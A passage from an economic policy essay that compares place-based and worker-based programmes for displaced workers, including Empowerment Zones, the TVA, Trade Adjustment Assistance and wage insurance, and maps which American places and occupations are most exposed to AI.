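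Busso, Gregory and Kline (2013), in *Assessing the Incidence and Efficiency of a Prominent Place Based Policy*, compared the zones with districts that applied and failed, or that won the status later. Local governments had nominated all of these areas, so they had similar problems. Between the early 1990s and 2000, employment grew 12–21% more in the zones than in the comparison districts. The estimates are imprecise because they come from only six cities.

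In 2000 about 404,000 people worked in the zones, but only 38,000 of them lived there. If the estimated effects apply to the zones as a whole, the programme added 40,000 to 55,000 jobs, and residents held about 5,000 of them. The federal government had spent roughly $600 million by then, which is $11,000–15,000 for each added job but more than $110,000 for each added job held by a resident.

Neither figure includes higher pay. Wages for residents who worked in the zone rose by about 13%, or $109 million a year, roughly twice what the government spent on the credits in 2000. The true gain could be as low as $38 million. Rents barely changed and few people moved in, so tenants kept most of the benefit. Homeowners reported a 28% rise in the value of their houses, but Busso and colleagues suspect the owners overestimated it.

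Busso and colleagues also estimated how much the credit distorted people's choices. If a credit persuades someone to take a job that is worth less to society than the worker's time, part of the money is wasted. The standard approximation is:

*loss = ½ × (% rise in jobs ÷ % subsidy) × subsidy rate × money spent*

They estimated that jobs eligible for the credit rose by 25% in response to the 20% subsidy. The loss is then ½ × 1.25 × 0.2 × $55 million, or about $6.9 million, which is 13% of the money spent. A credit that created no jobs would have no loss by this formula, because it would only transfer money to employers or workers, but it would be a failure to an official who wanted more jobs. The formula also counts every extra job as a distortion, so it leaves out the costs of joblessness to taxpayers and families that Austin and colleagues tried to measure.

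Opportunity Zones, which Congress created in 2017, do not require investors to hire anyone. Investors pay less tax on their capital gains if they reinvest them in any of more than 8,700 poor neighbourhoods that state governors chose. Freedman, Khanna and Neumark compared these neighbourhoods with eligible ones that were not chosen, and found little or no effect on residents' employment, earnings or poverty. Alina Arefeva and colleagues found that jobs in city zones grew a few percentage points faster than in similar neighbourhoods.

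The two results are compatible if people from elsewhere took most of the jobs. American neighbourhoods of this size have a few thousand residents, most of whom work somewhere else. There is no agreed cost per job, partly because the original law did not require investors to report how many jobs they created. In 2025 Congress made the scheme permanent and added reporting rules. A new set of zones takes effect in January 2027.

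### Dams, roads and European grants

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation founded in 1933, built dams, roads, schools and a 650-mile canal in one of the poorest regions of the United States. Federal funding came to about $20 billion in 2000 dollars, nearly three-quarters of it between 1940 and 1958. At its peak, the subsidy per household was about a tenth of a typical household's income. In 1959 Congress required the TVA's power business to fund itself.

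Congress had also considered authorities for six other regions, but political infighting stopped them. *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push* (Kline and Moretti, 2013) compares the TVA's 163 counties with the counties those authorities would have covered. From 1940 to 1960, farm and factory employment both grew about 10–12 percentage points more per decade in the TVA region. From 1960 to 2000, farm employment there grew 13–16 points less per decade, while factory employment still grew about 3 points more. Comparisons with the rest of the South and the rest of the country gave similar results.

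Kline and Moretti attribute the continued growth in factory jobs to agglomeration, the gain in productivity from having more factory workers nearby. But as Glaeser and Gottlieb argued, the regions that factories leave lose the same kind of benefit. Suppose productivity rises by 1% whenever the number of local factory workers rises by 10%. One region has 1,000 workers and another has 10,000, and 100 workers move from the second to the first. The small region grows by 10%, so its 1,000 original workers each produce 1% more, which is like having ten extra workers. The large region shrinks by 1%, so its workers each produce 0.1% less, which is like losing ten, and the country as a whole gains nothing.

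Kline and Moretti's estimates fit this pattern, since extra density had about the same effect on productivity everywhere. The TVA's long-run benefits still exceeded its costs, $23.8 billion to $17.3 billion, because roads and electricity made the region's factories more productive. They warn that this result depends on conditions in the 1930s, when much of the region lacked both roads and electricity. A region that already has good roads would probably gain less from new ones.

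Factory wages in the TVA region hardly rose, which suggests that employers could easily hire workers from local farms, other regions, or among people who had not worked for pay before. County records cannot show how many came from each group. The lasting gains were mostly in manufacturing and continued long after 1960, so many of the jobs went to people who were children when the TVA began in 1933 or not yet born.

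The evidence on jobs is less encouraging for the EU's grants to poorer regions. For many years the largest grants went to regions with an income per head below 75% of the EU average. Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich (2010), in *Going NUTS*, compared regions just below this limit with regions just above it. Income per head grew about 1.6 percentage points a year faster in the regions that qualified, but employment did not grow noticeably faster, so a cost per job makes little sense here. Each euro of grants produced about €1.20 of extra output.

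The same three economists later found that the grants sped up growth in only a minority of regions, which had better-educated workers and better-run governments. This is a problem for regional aid, because the places that most need help are often short of both. Barca would answer that outsiders should press local institutions to improve as a condition of the money.

### Tax breaks compared with services to firms

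American states mostly use tax breaks to attract employers. Bartik has estimated that such incentives change where a firm locates or expands in 2% to 25% of cases. The other firms would have made the same choice without them. A tax break of $25,000 per job that sways one firm in eight therefore costs $200,000 for each job it adds. The cost is $100,000 if it sways 25% of firms and $1.25 million if it sways 2%.

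Bartik estimates that tax incentives cost close to $200,000 per job overall. Customised services, such as advice to small manufacturers and college courses that train workers for a particular employer, cost less than a third as much. Infrastructure falls in between, and Bartik puts the TVA's cost at under $80,000 per job. A small manufacturer may not know which machine to buy or where to find a welder, and finds it hard to buy good advice. A large company choosing between two states has usually compared wages, suppliers and transport already, and the tax break adds little to the difference between them.

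The table compares the programmes. The cost figures are only roughly comparable, because in some of them a job that lasts two years counts the same as one that lasts twenty.

| Programme | Comparison | Effect on jobs | Cost per job | Who took the jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional Selective Assistance, Britain | Areas that gained or lost eligibility under EU rules | 10% more factory jobs for each 10 points of subsidy | $6,300 | Partly local unemployed people |
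| Regional investment subsidies, Germany | Counties with different subsidy cuts | 1% fewer factory jobs for each point cut | $19,000 | Probably mostly existing residents |
| Empowerment Zones, US | Rejected and later applicants | 12–21% more jobs | $11,000–15,000, or over $110,000 per job held by a resident | Mostly commuters |
| Opportunity Zones, US | Eligible neighbourhoods not chosen | From almost none to a few per cent | No agreed figure | Few zone residents |
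| Tennessee Valley Authority, US | Regions whose authorities Congress never approved | Lasting factory gains, temporary farm gains | Under $80,000 | Many from later generations |
| EU structural funds | Regions just above the income limit | No clear effect | Not meaningful | Not known |
| State and local tax incentives, US | Estimated share of firms swayed | 2–25% of subsidised jobs are additional | About $200,000 | Varies |

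### Recompete, Tech Hubs and aid to trade-hit communities

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set up two regional programmes under the Economic Development Administration. One of them, the Recompete Pilot Program, helps areas where unusually few people aged 25 to 54 have jobs. Congress authorised $1 billion for it but provided only $200 million. The programme drew more than 500 applicants, and in August 2024 six regions won about $184 million between them, including about $35 million for a coalition on Washington State's Olympic Peninsula.

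An average Recompete grant of $31 million would create about 1,600 jobs at the German cost per job, but only about 150 at Bartik's figure for tax incentives. The programme's plans resemble his cheaper options, since they combine training with help for employers and services such as childcare. The grants run for several years, so nobody can yet compare the six winners with the regions that lost. The losing regions should eventually make a good comparison group, because they also made detailed plans.

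The Tech Hubs programme aims to turn regions into centres for technologies such as semiconductors and biotechnology. Congress authorised $10 billion over five years but has provided a small fraction of that. The Biden administration named 31 hubs and gave 12 of them about $504 million in July 2024. It announced another $210 million for six hubs in January 2025, days before leaving office. In May 2025 Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, cancelled the second round, saying the selection had been rushed and unfair, and promised a new competition. The Trump administration's 2026 budget also proposed abolishing the Economic Development Administration.

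Anderson and Westwood (2026), in *The New Political Economy of Place-based Policymaking*, argue that regional development needs sustained local leadership and a long-term plan. They recommend that local officials build open ties with political parties so that all the main parties share the goal of helping struggling regions. They cite Pittsburgh and Greater Manchester as places that have made progress through long cooperation between governments, universities and firms. Neither has fully regained its former prosperity. Such plans are hard to evaluate because each is tailored to one place, so researchers have no obvious comparison. The same problem affects case studies, such as the eight in the OECD's *Place-based policies for displaced workers* on how regions coped with past economic shocks.

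American aid to communities that lost jobs to trade has been even less secure. The NAFTA-era county programme started slowly and had a budget of less than $45 million. Even at the German cost per job, that budget would have created only about 2,400 jobs across all the counties that qualified. Equitable Growth reports that in 2001 congressional auditors examined six communities that had lost many jobs to imports and described the available help as "limited, targeted, and short-term".

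In 2002 the Senate passed an early version of Trade Adjustment Assistance for Communities, but negotiators removed it from the final trade bill. Congress did not enact the programme until 2009, and it was short-lived. The places hurt by competition from China therefore received almost no targeted regional aid during the worst years. Nobody can say whether such aid would have worked, because these programmes were too small to evaluate properly.

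### Displaced workers or the next workforce

A programme can only reach displaced workers if it takes effect soon after they lose their jobs. The Empowerment Zones began in 1994, but employment gains were not clear until about 1997 because firms were slow to claim the credits. A plant worker laid off at 58 in 1994 would have been 61 by then. The NAFTA programme had barely begun lending after about three years. A government could shorten the wait by setting up a scheme before the closures, as Germany has tried to do in its lignite regions.

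The jobs also have to suit local people who are out of work. Investment subsidies for ordinary factories created such jobs in Britain and Germany, where they reduced unemployment. Customised training has a similar advantage because it teaches skills that an employer has already said it will pay for. A Tech Hub that develops quantum computers will mainly hire engineers and technicians. Some may grow up nearby if the local schools and colleges are good enough, but few will be laid-off machinists in their fifties.

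Hiring conditions also help, but only the workers they cover. The Empowerment Zone credit paid only for workers who lived in the zone, and those workers gained both jobs and pay. Opportunity Zones had no such condition, and residents gained little. The Empowerment Zone credit did not, however, distinguish residents who had just lost a career from those who had never had a steady job. To favour displaced workers, a government would have to pay employers to hire former workers from a list of closed workplaces. Many firms might ignore such a credit, since even the simpler Empowerment Zone credit attracted mostly large employers.

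Infrastructure, universities and research centres mainly help an area's next workforce. They take years to build, and newcomers and school-leavers are often better placed than displaced workers to take the resulting jobs. These projects may still be the better investment for a community that wants to survive, as the TVA's long run of factory growth suggests. But a government that chooses them should pay displaced workers separately, because much of the growth can come after those workers reach retirement age. Someone who lost a job at 50 in 1933 would have been 77 when the subsidies for the TVA's dams ended, and the region's factories were still hiring then.

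## How well support tied to the worker performs

Support paid directly to displaced workers can fail by doing little for recipients or by reaching too few of those who lose their jobs. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the longest-running American example, has a mixed record of helping participants and a poor record of reaching displaced workers.

### How many workers TAA reached

Officials approved the first workers in November 1969, seven years after Congress created TAA. In 1974 Congress loosened the rules and gave officials 60 days to decide each case. Between 1975 and 1981 they approved 1.3 million workers, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. President Reagan then persuaded Congress to cut the payments, according to Equitable Growth. Officials approved 81% of applications in 1980 but fewer than 15% in 1981 and 1982. Applications fell too, perhaps because many workers thought the programme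 had closed.

TAA was still small when Chinese imports surged. The China shock reduced US employment by as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, including those affected by imports from other countries, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. This comparison somewhat understates TAA's reach, because some of the 2 million were jobs that young people never got rather than layoffs, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

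D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, found that about half of eligible workers received substantial help from TAA. About half of those, or roughly 25 of every 100 eligible workers, received training that TAA paid for. Among participants who had trained for an occupation and had a job four years after their layoff, 37% were working in that occupation. So probably fewer than ten of every 100 eligible workers ended up working in the occupation they had trained for through TAA.

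Getting Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was slow. Someone, often a union, had to file a petition for the whole workplace. The Labor Department then investigated whether trade had caused the layoffs, and if it agreed, the state asked the employer for the workers' names and wrote to them. Some waited months or years for help. Under rules from 2002, workers who qualified had only weeks to enrol in training or lose their income support, and some state officials thought this rushed people who had just lost a career. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, cites research showing that workers hit by Chinese imports turned to disability insurance rather than TAA.

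Since July 2022 the Labor Department has been unable to approve new groups of workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance, though Congress still funds earlier participants, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). Workers at approved plants who had not yet lost their jobs by then lost eligibility, including 1,925 at Electrolux in Tennessee. By March 2025 the department was holding 1,147 petitions, covering 192,296 workers, that it could not investigate. *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (U.S. Department of Labor, 2025) lists many office employers among them, including a Wells Fargo site in California with 1,511 workers and the insurer State Farm in Illinois with 451. Nobody has checked whether trade cost these people their jobs, but their petitions suggest that office workers would use such a programme.

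### Why evaluations of TAA disagree

D'Amico and Schochet evaluated TAA for the Labor Department at two research firms, Social Policy Research Associates and Mathematica. They could not assign help at random, because everyone who qualified was entitled to it. So they matched participants from workplaces approved in 2005 and 2006 with other people claiming unemployment benefit who had similar ages, schooling, past pay and local labour markets, and followed both groups for four years.

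Participants spent about eight times as many weeks in education and training as the comparison group, so they worked and earned much less for the first two years. By the fourth year they had nearly caught up, earning $3,300 less than similar claimants in general but about the same as claimants who had used up their unemployment benefit.

Comparing participants in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) with everyone who claimed unemployment benefit makes TAA look worse than it was. That group includes people who found a job within a month of claiming, and eligible workers who did so would probably never have enrolled in TAA. Comparing participants only with people who ran out of benefit makes TAA look better than it was, because that group leaves out everyone who found work quickly. D'Amico and Schochet treat the two results as the lower and upper limits of the true effect.

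D'Amico and Schochet concluded that society lost a net $53,802 per participant in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). For the gains to exceed the costs, participants would have had to earn $2,124 a year more than the general comparison group from the fifth year until retirement, or $757 a year more than people who had run out of benefits. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, used the evaluation to call TAA ineffective and costly (Muhlhausen 2013, *Trade Adjustment Assistance*). D'Amico and Schochet were more cautious because about half of the trainees finished their courses after the Great Recession had begun, while many people in the comparison group had found work before it. Four years may also be too short to judge courses that could last more than two.

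Hyman's study makes a better comparison, between workers whose petitions the Labor Department gave to lenient investigators and those whose petitions went to strict ones. Suppose a lenient investigator approves 80% of cases and a strict one approves 60% of similar cases. If the lenient investigator's workers earn $10,000 more on average over ten years, the difference must come from the extra 20% who got approval, so approval raises their earnings by $10,000 ÷ 0.2, or $50,000 each. Hyman found a gain of about that size in records of roughly 300,000 workers over 20 years.

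Approved workers gave up about $10,000 of income while they trained. They then earned more than similar workers whose applications had failed, both because more of them had jobs and because their pay was higher. The yearly gain disappeared by the tenth year only in states where training was short. Hyman estimates the programme's annual rate of return at 0% to 9.1%, and regards this as a minimum because many approved workers never used the benefits. The estimate applies to borderline petitions, which some investigators would approve and others would deny. It also leaves out any extra layoffs by firms that knew their workers would get help.

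Timing explains part of the disagreement. A four-year study counts most of the cost of training and few of the benefits, and the recession hid some of those. But timing can't explain all of it, since the gains Hyman found were largest in the early years, when D'Amico and Schochet still found participants level with nonparticipants or behind them. The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the rest. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because an investigator's habits are probably unrelated to how employable a group of workers is.

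In both studies, training mattered more than income support. Participants who drew TAA payments without training did badly throughout D'Amico and Schochet's study, and Hyman attributes the lasting gains to training. Short courses may therefore be poor value for money. In 2026 the federal government began Workforce Pell, which extends its main college grant to short job-training courses, and colleges were seeking approval for theirs in August (PBS News, *Students see openings to afford short-term job training with Pell grant expansion*, 2026). These courses last less than 15 weeks.

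Hyman also found that TAA helped people leave depressed areas. In counties with high unemployment, approved workers were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry. Relocation payments alone have had weaker effects elsewhere, so TAA's larger effect may be because training gave people a reason to move.

### Wage insurance

TAA's wage insurance paid workers aged 50 and over half of any drop in pay for up to two years, with a maximum of $10,000 in total. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 a year to $40,000 received $5,000 a year for two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $30,000 received $10,000 in the first year and nothing in the second.

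The payment makes a low offer more attractive. A worker who might have turned down $40,000 may accept it if the payment brings the total to $45,000. This could push people into poor jobs, but it could also get them back to work before employers start to see them as long-term unemployed.

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) tested the policy by comparing people who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with people who lost theirs when slightly younger. The two groups had similar careers, but only the older group qualified immediately. The rules for disability benefits also become easier at 50, which leads some people to stop working, so the researchers made the same comparison among workers whose Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) petitions had failed and subtracted that difference from the first.

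Two years after the layoff, employment among approved workers was 8.8 percentage points higher just above age 50 than just below it. Among workers with failed petitions, it was 7.7 points lower. The estimated effect of wage insurance is the difference, 16.5 points, so nearly half of it depends on the assumption that easier disability rules at 50 affected both groups equally. Hyman and colleagues tested this at age 55, when the disability rules ease again but wage insurance doesn't change. Employment among approved workers fell at 55 by about as much as it had fallen at 50 among workers with failed petitions, which supports the assumption.

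Over four years, workers eligible for the insurance earned $18,260 more than a base of $68,630, not counting the insurance payments. About two-thirds of the gain came from being in work more often, since their first spell without a job was about three months shorter. They were no more likely to change industry or move, and their new jobs paid about the same as other people's. The effect on employment had disappeared by the fourth year.

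The scheme appears to have paid for itself. By the fourth year, higher tax receipts and lower unemployment benefits had saved the government $10,818 per eligible worker. Payments cost about $2,970 per eligible worker and administration about $149. The effects of insuring millions of people are less certain. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, so employers had no reason to change what they offered. If most applicants had a subsidy, some employers might pay less.

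Other countries have had less success, perhaps because of their rules.

| Scheme | Share of the pay gap covered | Main obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, from 2009 | 50% for up to two years | Workplace needed TAA approval | More work and higher earnings |
| Canada, experiment in five cities | 75% for two years | Full-time job needed within 26 weeks | Modest effects, few users |
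| Germany | 50%, then 30% in the second year | Had to apply before starting the new job | Few users, so estimates are unclear |

The American pilot scheme, which began in 2002, also gave workers 26 weeks to find a job, and few people used it. Congress dropped the deadline in 2009, and more than 40% of the eligible workers who found jobs took longer than 26 weeks. But only about 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021. In a survey, just 53% of eligible workers knew wage insurance existed. Hyman and colleagues' main results come from the half of approved workplaces where they expected more people to use it. Including the other half weakened the results but didn't change the conclusion.

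Wage insurance on these terms would do little for well-paid office workers. It covered only new jobs paying up to $50,000, so a software developer whose pay fell from $130,000 to $90,000 would get nothing. A government could raise the limits, but nobody has tested whether the scheme would still pay for itself. The effect on workers much younger than 50 is also unknown.

Hyman and colleagues suggest offering wage insurance in particular places, since it gets people back to work without changing whether they move. It would then be a people-based policy with place-based eligibility, much like the regional wage subsidy that Austin and colleagues proposed. But Hyman and colleagues found no difference in the effect of wage insurance between counties with high and low unemployment, so their results give little reason to prefer one place to another.

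### Training for jobs that employers want to fill

Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, doubts that retraining can do much for people who lose jobs to AI. Jacobs writes that a randomised trial of the main federal training programme of the 1980s showed no significant gains, but the trial's published results show modest gains for adults and little for young people. A later trial found that one-to-one career counselling raised employment and earnings, but that the offer of training did not within 30 months. Jacobs also reports that participants in Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) still earned slightly less than other workers after four years, but this is the lower of D'Amico and Schochet's two estimates.

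Jacobs, who also works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, concludes that retraining should be only one part of the response. The wider argument for this is stronger than the summary of the evidence. Training doesn't create well-paid jobs, so if AI reduces their number, more people will compete for those that remain. Some people can't afford months without pay or don't want to start again near retirement. Training providers have to guess which jobs will last. They have often trained people for jobs that were also easy to automate, and AI makes the guess harder.

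Sector-focused programmes, the kind Leibenluft recommends, have done better. They train people for industries where local employers are hiring, teach general workplace skills, and help with finding a job and with problems such as childcare. The economist Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes and found that participants' earnings rose by more than 10% and that the gains lasted. Leibenluft notes that these programmes are relatively expensive.

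These trials mostly enrolled low-paid workers, and the programmes screened applicants before accepting them. A former claims manager who earned $90,000 may gain much less from a course that leads to a $50,000 job. Because of the screening, a programme can be very good for its participants and still unsuitable for most displaced workers. Jacobs adds that such a programme may change who gets the good jobs without increasing their number.

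### Company funds, the European fund and unemployment insurance

In 1959 the meatpacker Armour and its unions agreed to set up a fund to help workers whose plants were closing, and workers did not need to petition for that help. A committee of company representatives, union representatives and outside experts ran the fund. The committee could start work before production ended and change its methods from one closure to the next. Its first attempts went badly. In Oklahoma City, testers thought that only about 60 of 170 applicants would benefit from retraining. The committee later relied more on moving people to other plants and made better use of government programmes.

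The fund could reach every worker at a closing plant, but it depended on a union strong enough to demand it and a company rich enough to pay. Few American office workers belong to a union. Unions also filed many of the TAA petitions and helped members claim benefits, so a programme like TAA would probably reach fewer people in offices than in factories.

The European Union has run a public version, the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, since 2007. It pays part of the cost when member states give laid-off workers training, advice and help finding jobs. By 2024 it had offered help to nearly 170,000 workers, a small number for seventeen years, at a cost of about €700 million, or roughly €4,000 each. In 2013 the European Court of Auditors found that nearly all eligible workers in the cases it examined had received some personal help, a far better rate than TAA's. But approval took most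 of a year, and about a third of the money went on income support that member states would have paid anyway. There is little good evidence on how much the fund helps, because most reports count the participants who found work without comparing them with non-participants.

At first a government had to link the layoffs to globalisation. Since 2021 the fund has covered large restructurings whatever their cause, so a government does not have to prove that AI was responsible. It still normally has to show at least 200 job losses at one firm, or in one industry or region, within a few months. If 200 small firms across a country each laid off one bookkeeper, those workers would usually get nothing from the fund.

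Unemployment insurance has no such threshold and needs no petition, but it also misses some people. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that benefit claims in 2026 were not rising with unemployment. In October 2026, Ron Wyden and three other Democratic senators proposed the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act*, which would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. It would also create a "transition wage" for people who retrain and a jobseeker allowance.

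### What happens to the neighbours

TAA did not cover many of the local people hurt by a plant closure. From 2009 it covered service workers as well as factory workers, and it could also cover workers at the plant's suppliers and some of its business customers, but not those at the shops where the plant's workers spent their pay. Those shops may even have lost some customers because TAA helped workers leave depressed areas.

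Helping one worker find a job can also leave a neighbour without one. If a town has 300 vacancies and 1,000 people looking for work, a course that helps 50 former machinists get jobs there may simply mean that 50 other people don't. An evaluation could still show a large gain. If the machinists' comparison group lives in the same town, it includes some of the people they beat to the jobs, so comparing the two groups exaggerates the course's effect. TAA was probably too small for this to matter much, but a programme for millions of displaced workers would not be. This competition for jobs makes the case for creating jobs alongside training stronger in a depressed town than in a city with plenty of vacancies.

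TAA may, however, have affected how whole communities voted. Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 presidential election, voters punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where officials had rejected a larger share of TAA applicants. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with more successful TAA petitions later filed fewer requests for protection from imports. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump's 2016 vote share was slightly lower in counties with higher TAA approval rates.

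These studies are inconclusive because approval rates may differ between counties for reasons that also affect votes. But easing opposition to trade was one of TAA's original purposes, and D'Amico and Schochet did not count it when they estimated a loss of $53,802. They thought that if TAA had made free-trade laws even modestly easier to pass, its benefits would have exceeded its costs. Free trade also put many people out of work, including most of those TAA never reached.

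## Where AI-exposed work is located

Factories and mines cluster, so after a closure officials could usually see which towns needed help. Office work is much harder to map, because hospitals, schools, builders and councils all employ people who keep records and answer messages. Researchers have drawn several maps of AI exposure and broadly agree on which cities are most exposed, but the gaps between places are smaller than those that trade and mining produced.

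### How to score a place

Researchers usually begin with the ratings that ask whether AI could double a worker's productivity at a task, which come from OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. A task counts as fully exposed if a chatbot alone could do that, and as half exposed if it would take extra software built around the model. An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks, and a place's exposure depends on its mix of occupations:

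*local exposure = Σ (occupation's share of local jobs) × (occupation's exposure)*

Suppose a clerk has ten tasks, of which four are fully exposed to AI and four are half exposed. Each half-exposed task counts as half, so the clerk's exposure is 6 out of 10, or 60%. A care worker with two half-exposed tasks out of ten has an exposure of 10%. Local exposure is the average across workers, so in a town with 4,000 clerks and 6,000 care workers it is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%, or 30%. In a town with 2,000 clerks and 8,000 care workers, it is 20%.

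Some maps instead report the share of workers with at least half their tasks exposed. That share is 40% in the first town and 20% in the second, so the towns look further apart on this measure. Readers need to know which measure a map uses, and the sources don't always make it clear.

A second method uses records of what people ask AI to do. Anthropic publishes this data for its model Claude, separating requests in which Claude does a task with little human input from those in which someone works through the task with it. If the first kind counts fully and the second counts half, a clerk whose ten tasks include two of each kind scores 30%. With care workers at zero, the two towns score 12% and 6%, lower than they do under the ratings. The scores also depend on who uses Claude. Programmers use it heavily, which probably makes software cities rank higher.

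### What the maps show

Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* (2025) applied the OpenAI ratings to local jobs. San Jose, San Francisco, Durham, New York and Washington were among the most exposed metropolitan areas, and Las Vegas, Toledo and Fort Wayne were among the least. This reversed the pattern Brookings had found for earlier automation, which mostly disrupted small, less-educated communities in the South and the industrial Midwest.

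San Jose scored 43% and Las Vegas 31%. Brookings describes these figures as the share of workers who could see AI change half or more of their tasks, but its method note describes averaging the ratings, which gave a different result in the example above. Within California, scores ranged from 26.7% in rural Mono County to 42.8% in Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley. Most places are far from both extremes. The average was 35% in metropolitan areas and 30% outside them.

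The newer map, from *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026), uses the Claude data and gives automated use twice the weight of collaborative use. Massachusetts, New York, California and the Washington area score between 13% and 17%, while Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota score 10–11%. The most exposed counties include those containing Manhattan, San Francisco, Seattle, Minneapolis and Boulder, Colorado. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, and those 62 hold three-quarters of the group's population. Muro and colleagues attribute this to where office workers live, not to anything about AI itself.

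In 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, rated almost 2,900 skills by how far generative AI could take them over, then ranked 386 metropolitan areas by the share of such skills in a typical local job advert. San Jose scored highest (59), followed by Seattle (57), Washington (54), San Francisco (53) and Austin (52). The top ten also included Lexington Park in Maryland, home to a naval air station, and Huntsville in Alabama, a centre of rocket research. Homosassa Springs in Florida and Gettysburg in Pennsylvania scored lowest, at about 40. The average was 44, so most areas must be near the bottom of the range, with a few technology cities far above them.

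Maps of AI exposure based on job adverts can mislead. If a city's software companies stop hiring, nursing and retail make up more of its adverts, so its exposure score falls just as its programmers find it harder to get work. The Indeed Hiring Lab reports that job postings are already somewhat lower in highly exposed areas.

### Why trade exposure was more uneven

Between 2000 and 2007, Chinese imports per worker grew about four times as much in a heavily exposed commuting zone (the 90th percentile) as in a lightly exposed one (the 10th), according to *The China Syndrome*. San Jose's AI-exposure score on the Brookings map is only about 1.4 times that of Las Vegas, though the two cities are near opposite ends of the list.

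AI exposure is spread more evenly across places than trade exposure, mostly because researchers calculate trade exposure from local industries and AI exposure from local occupations. Many towns have no furniture factory, but every town needs clerks, teachers and managers.

Job losses could still vary much more between places than exposure scores do. Suppose AI displaced a tenth of all programmers and nobody else. A city where programmers hold 6% of the jobs would lose 0.6% of its employment, while a city where they hold 0.5% would lose 0.05%, a twelvefold difference, even if the two cities' overall exposure differs by less than half. Evenly spread exposure will lead to evenly spread losses only if AI displaces exposed occupations at roughly similar rates, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

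### Exposed workers who would struggle to adapt

On an exposure map, a programmer with a year's savings counts the same as a secretary with none. Manning and Aguirre therefore built an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well workers could cope with displacement. It has four ingredients:

- the typical worker's savings, minus unsecured debt and leaving out homes, businesses and cars
- how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on those that have many jobs or are growing
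- how densely packed with jobs the areas are where its workers live
- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which counts against it

An occupation's score is the average of four ingredients, each measured in standard deviations above or below the mean. Occupations are then ranked from 0 to 100 by score. An occupation that is one standard deviation above the mean on savings, one below on density and at the mean on the other two has a score of zero, which puts it near the middle of the ranking.

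Density matters because displaced workers do better where there are many employers and openings for their skills. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Moretti and Yi on American firm closures, which found that workers in larger labour markets were more likely to find a new job, especially graduates and specialists.

The index covers 356 occupations and about 96% of the American workforce. The most exposed quarter of workers includes 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, 6.1 million (4.2% of the workforce) are in the bottom quarter for capacity, and the other 4.5 million are in between. Workers in more exposed jobs tend to have higher capacity, largely because they have more savings, but some jobs with nearly identical exposure are at opposite ends of the capacity ranking.

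| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Software testers | 60% | 97 | 200,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Other secretaries and assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

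General office clerks, medical secretaries and the last group in the table make up about 5 million of the 6.1 million workers. The rest are in smaller occupations, such as payroll clerks, insurance agents and court clerks. About 86% of the 6.1 million are women, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

These workers are concentrated in quite different places from AI-exposed work as a whole. They hold 3.9% of jobs in the average area, but only 2.9% in San Jose, 3.1% in Seattle and 3.4% in San Francisco. Their share is highest in college towns such as Laramie in Wyoming, Stillwater in Oklahoma and Huntsville in Texas, and in small state capitals such as Springfield in Illinois, Carson City in Nevada and Frankfort in Kentucky. Universities and state governments employ many clerks, and in a small place one such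 employer can account for much of the local office work.

The share varies little here too, from 2.4% to 6.9% across 927 areas, and it is between 3.1% and 5.2% in nine out of ten. By comparison, coal employed more than 36% of workers in the most coal-dependent American counties in 2011. Big cities also have far more of these workers than small towns. A town with 20,000 jobs and the top share of 6.9% would have about 1,400 of them, while a city with 3 million jobs and San Francisco's share would have about 100,000.

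I suspect the map understates the difference between small towns and cities. The index gives each occupation a single national score, so a secretary in Laramie is rated as adaptable as one in Chicago, who has hundreds of other offices to apply to. The map therefore shows differences in which jobs places have, but not in how hard it would be to find another job there.

A bigger worry is that the evidence behind the index comes from ordinary layoffs, in which one employer or industry shrinks while related jobs elsewhere survive. Manning and colleagues say the index may be most informative in such cases. If AI cuts payroll, bookkeeping and insurance jobs together, a payroll clerk will still have skills that match a bookkeeper's, but that won't help the clerk find work. The same problem applies to financial analysts, whose score of 99 partly reflects how many other analytical jobs they could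 do today.

### Job losses so far

The best evidence on young workers comes from the records of ADP, a payroll processor. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no widespread displacement. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI grew by about 4%.

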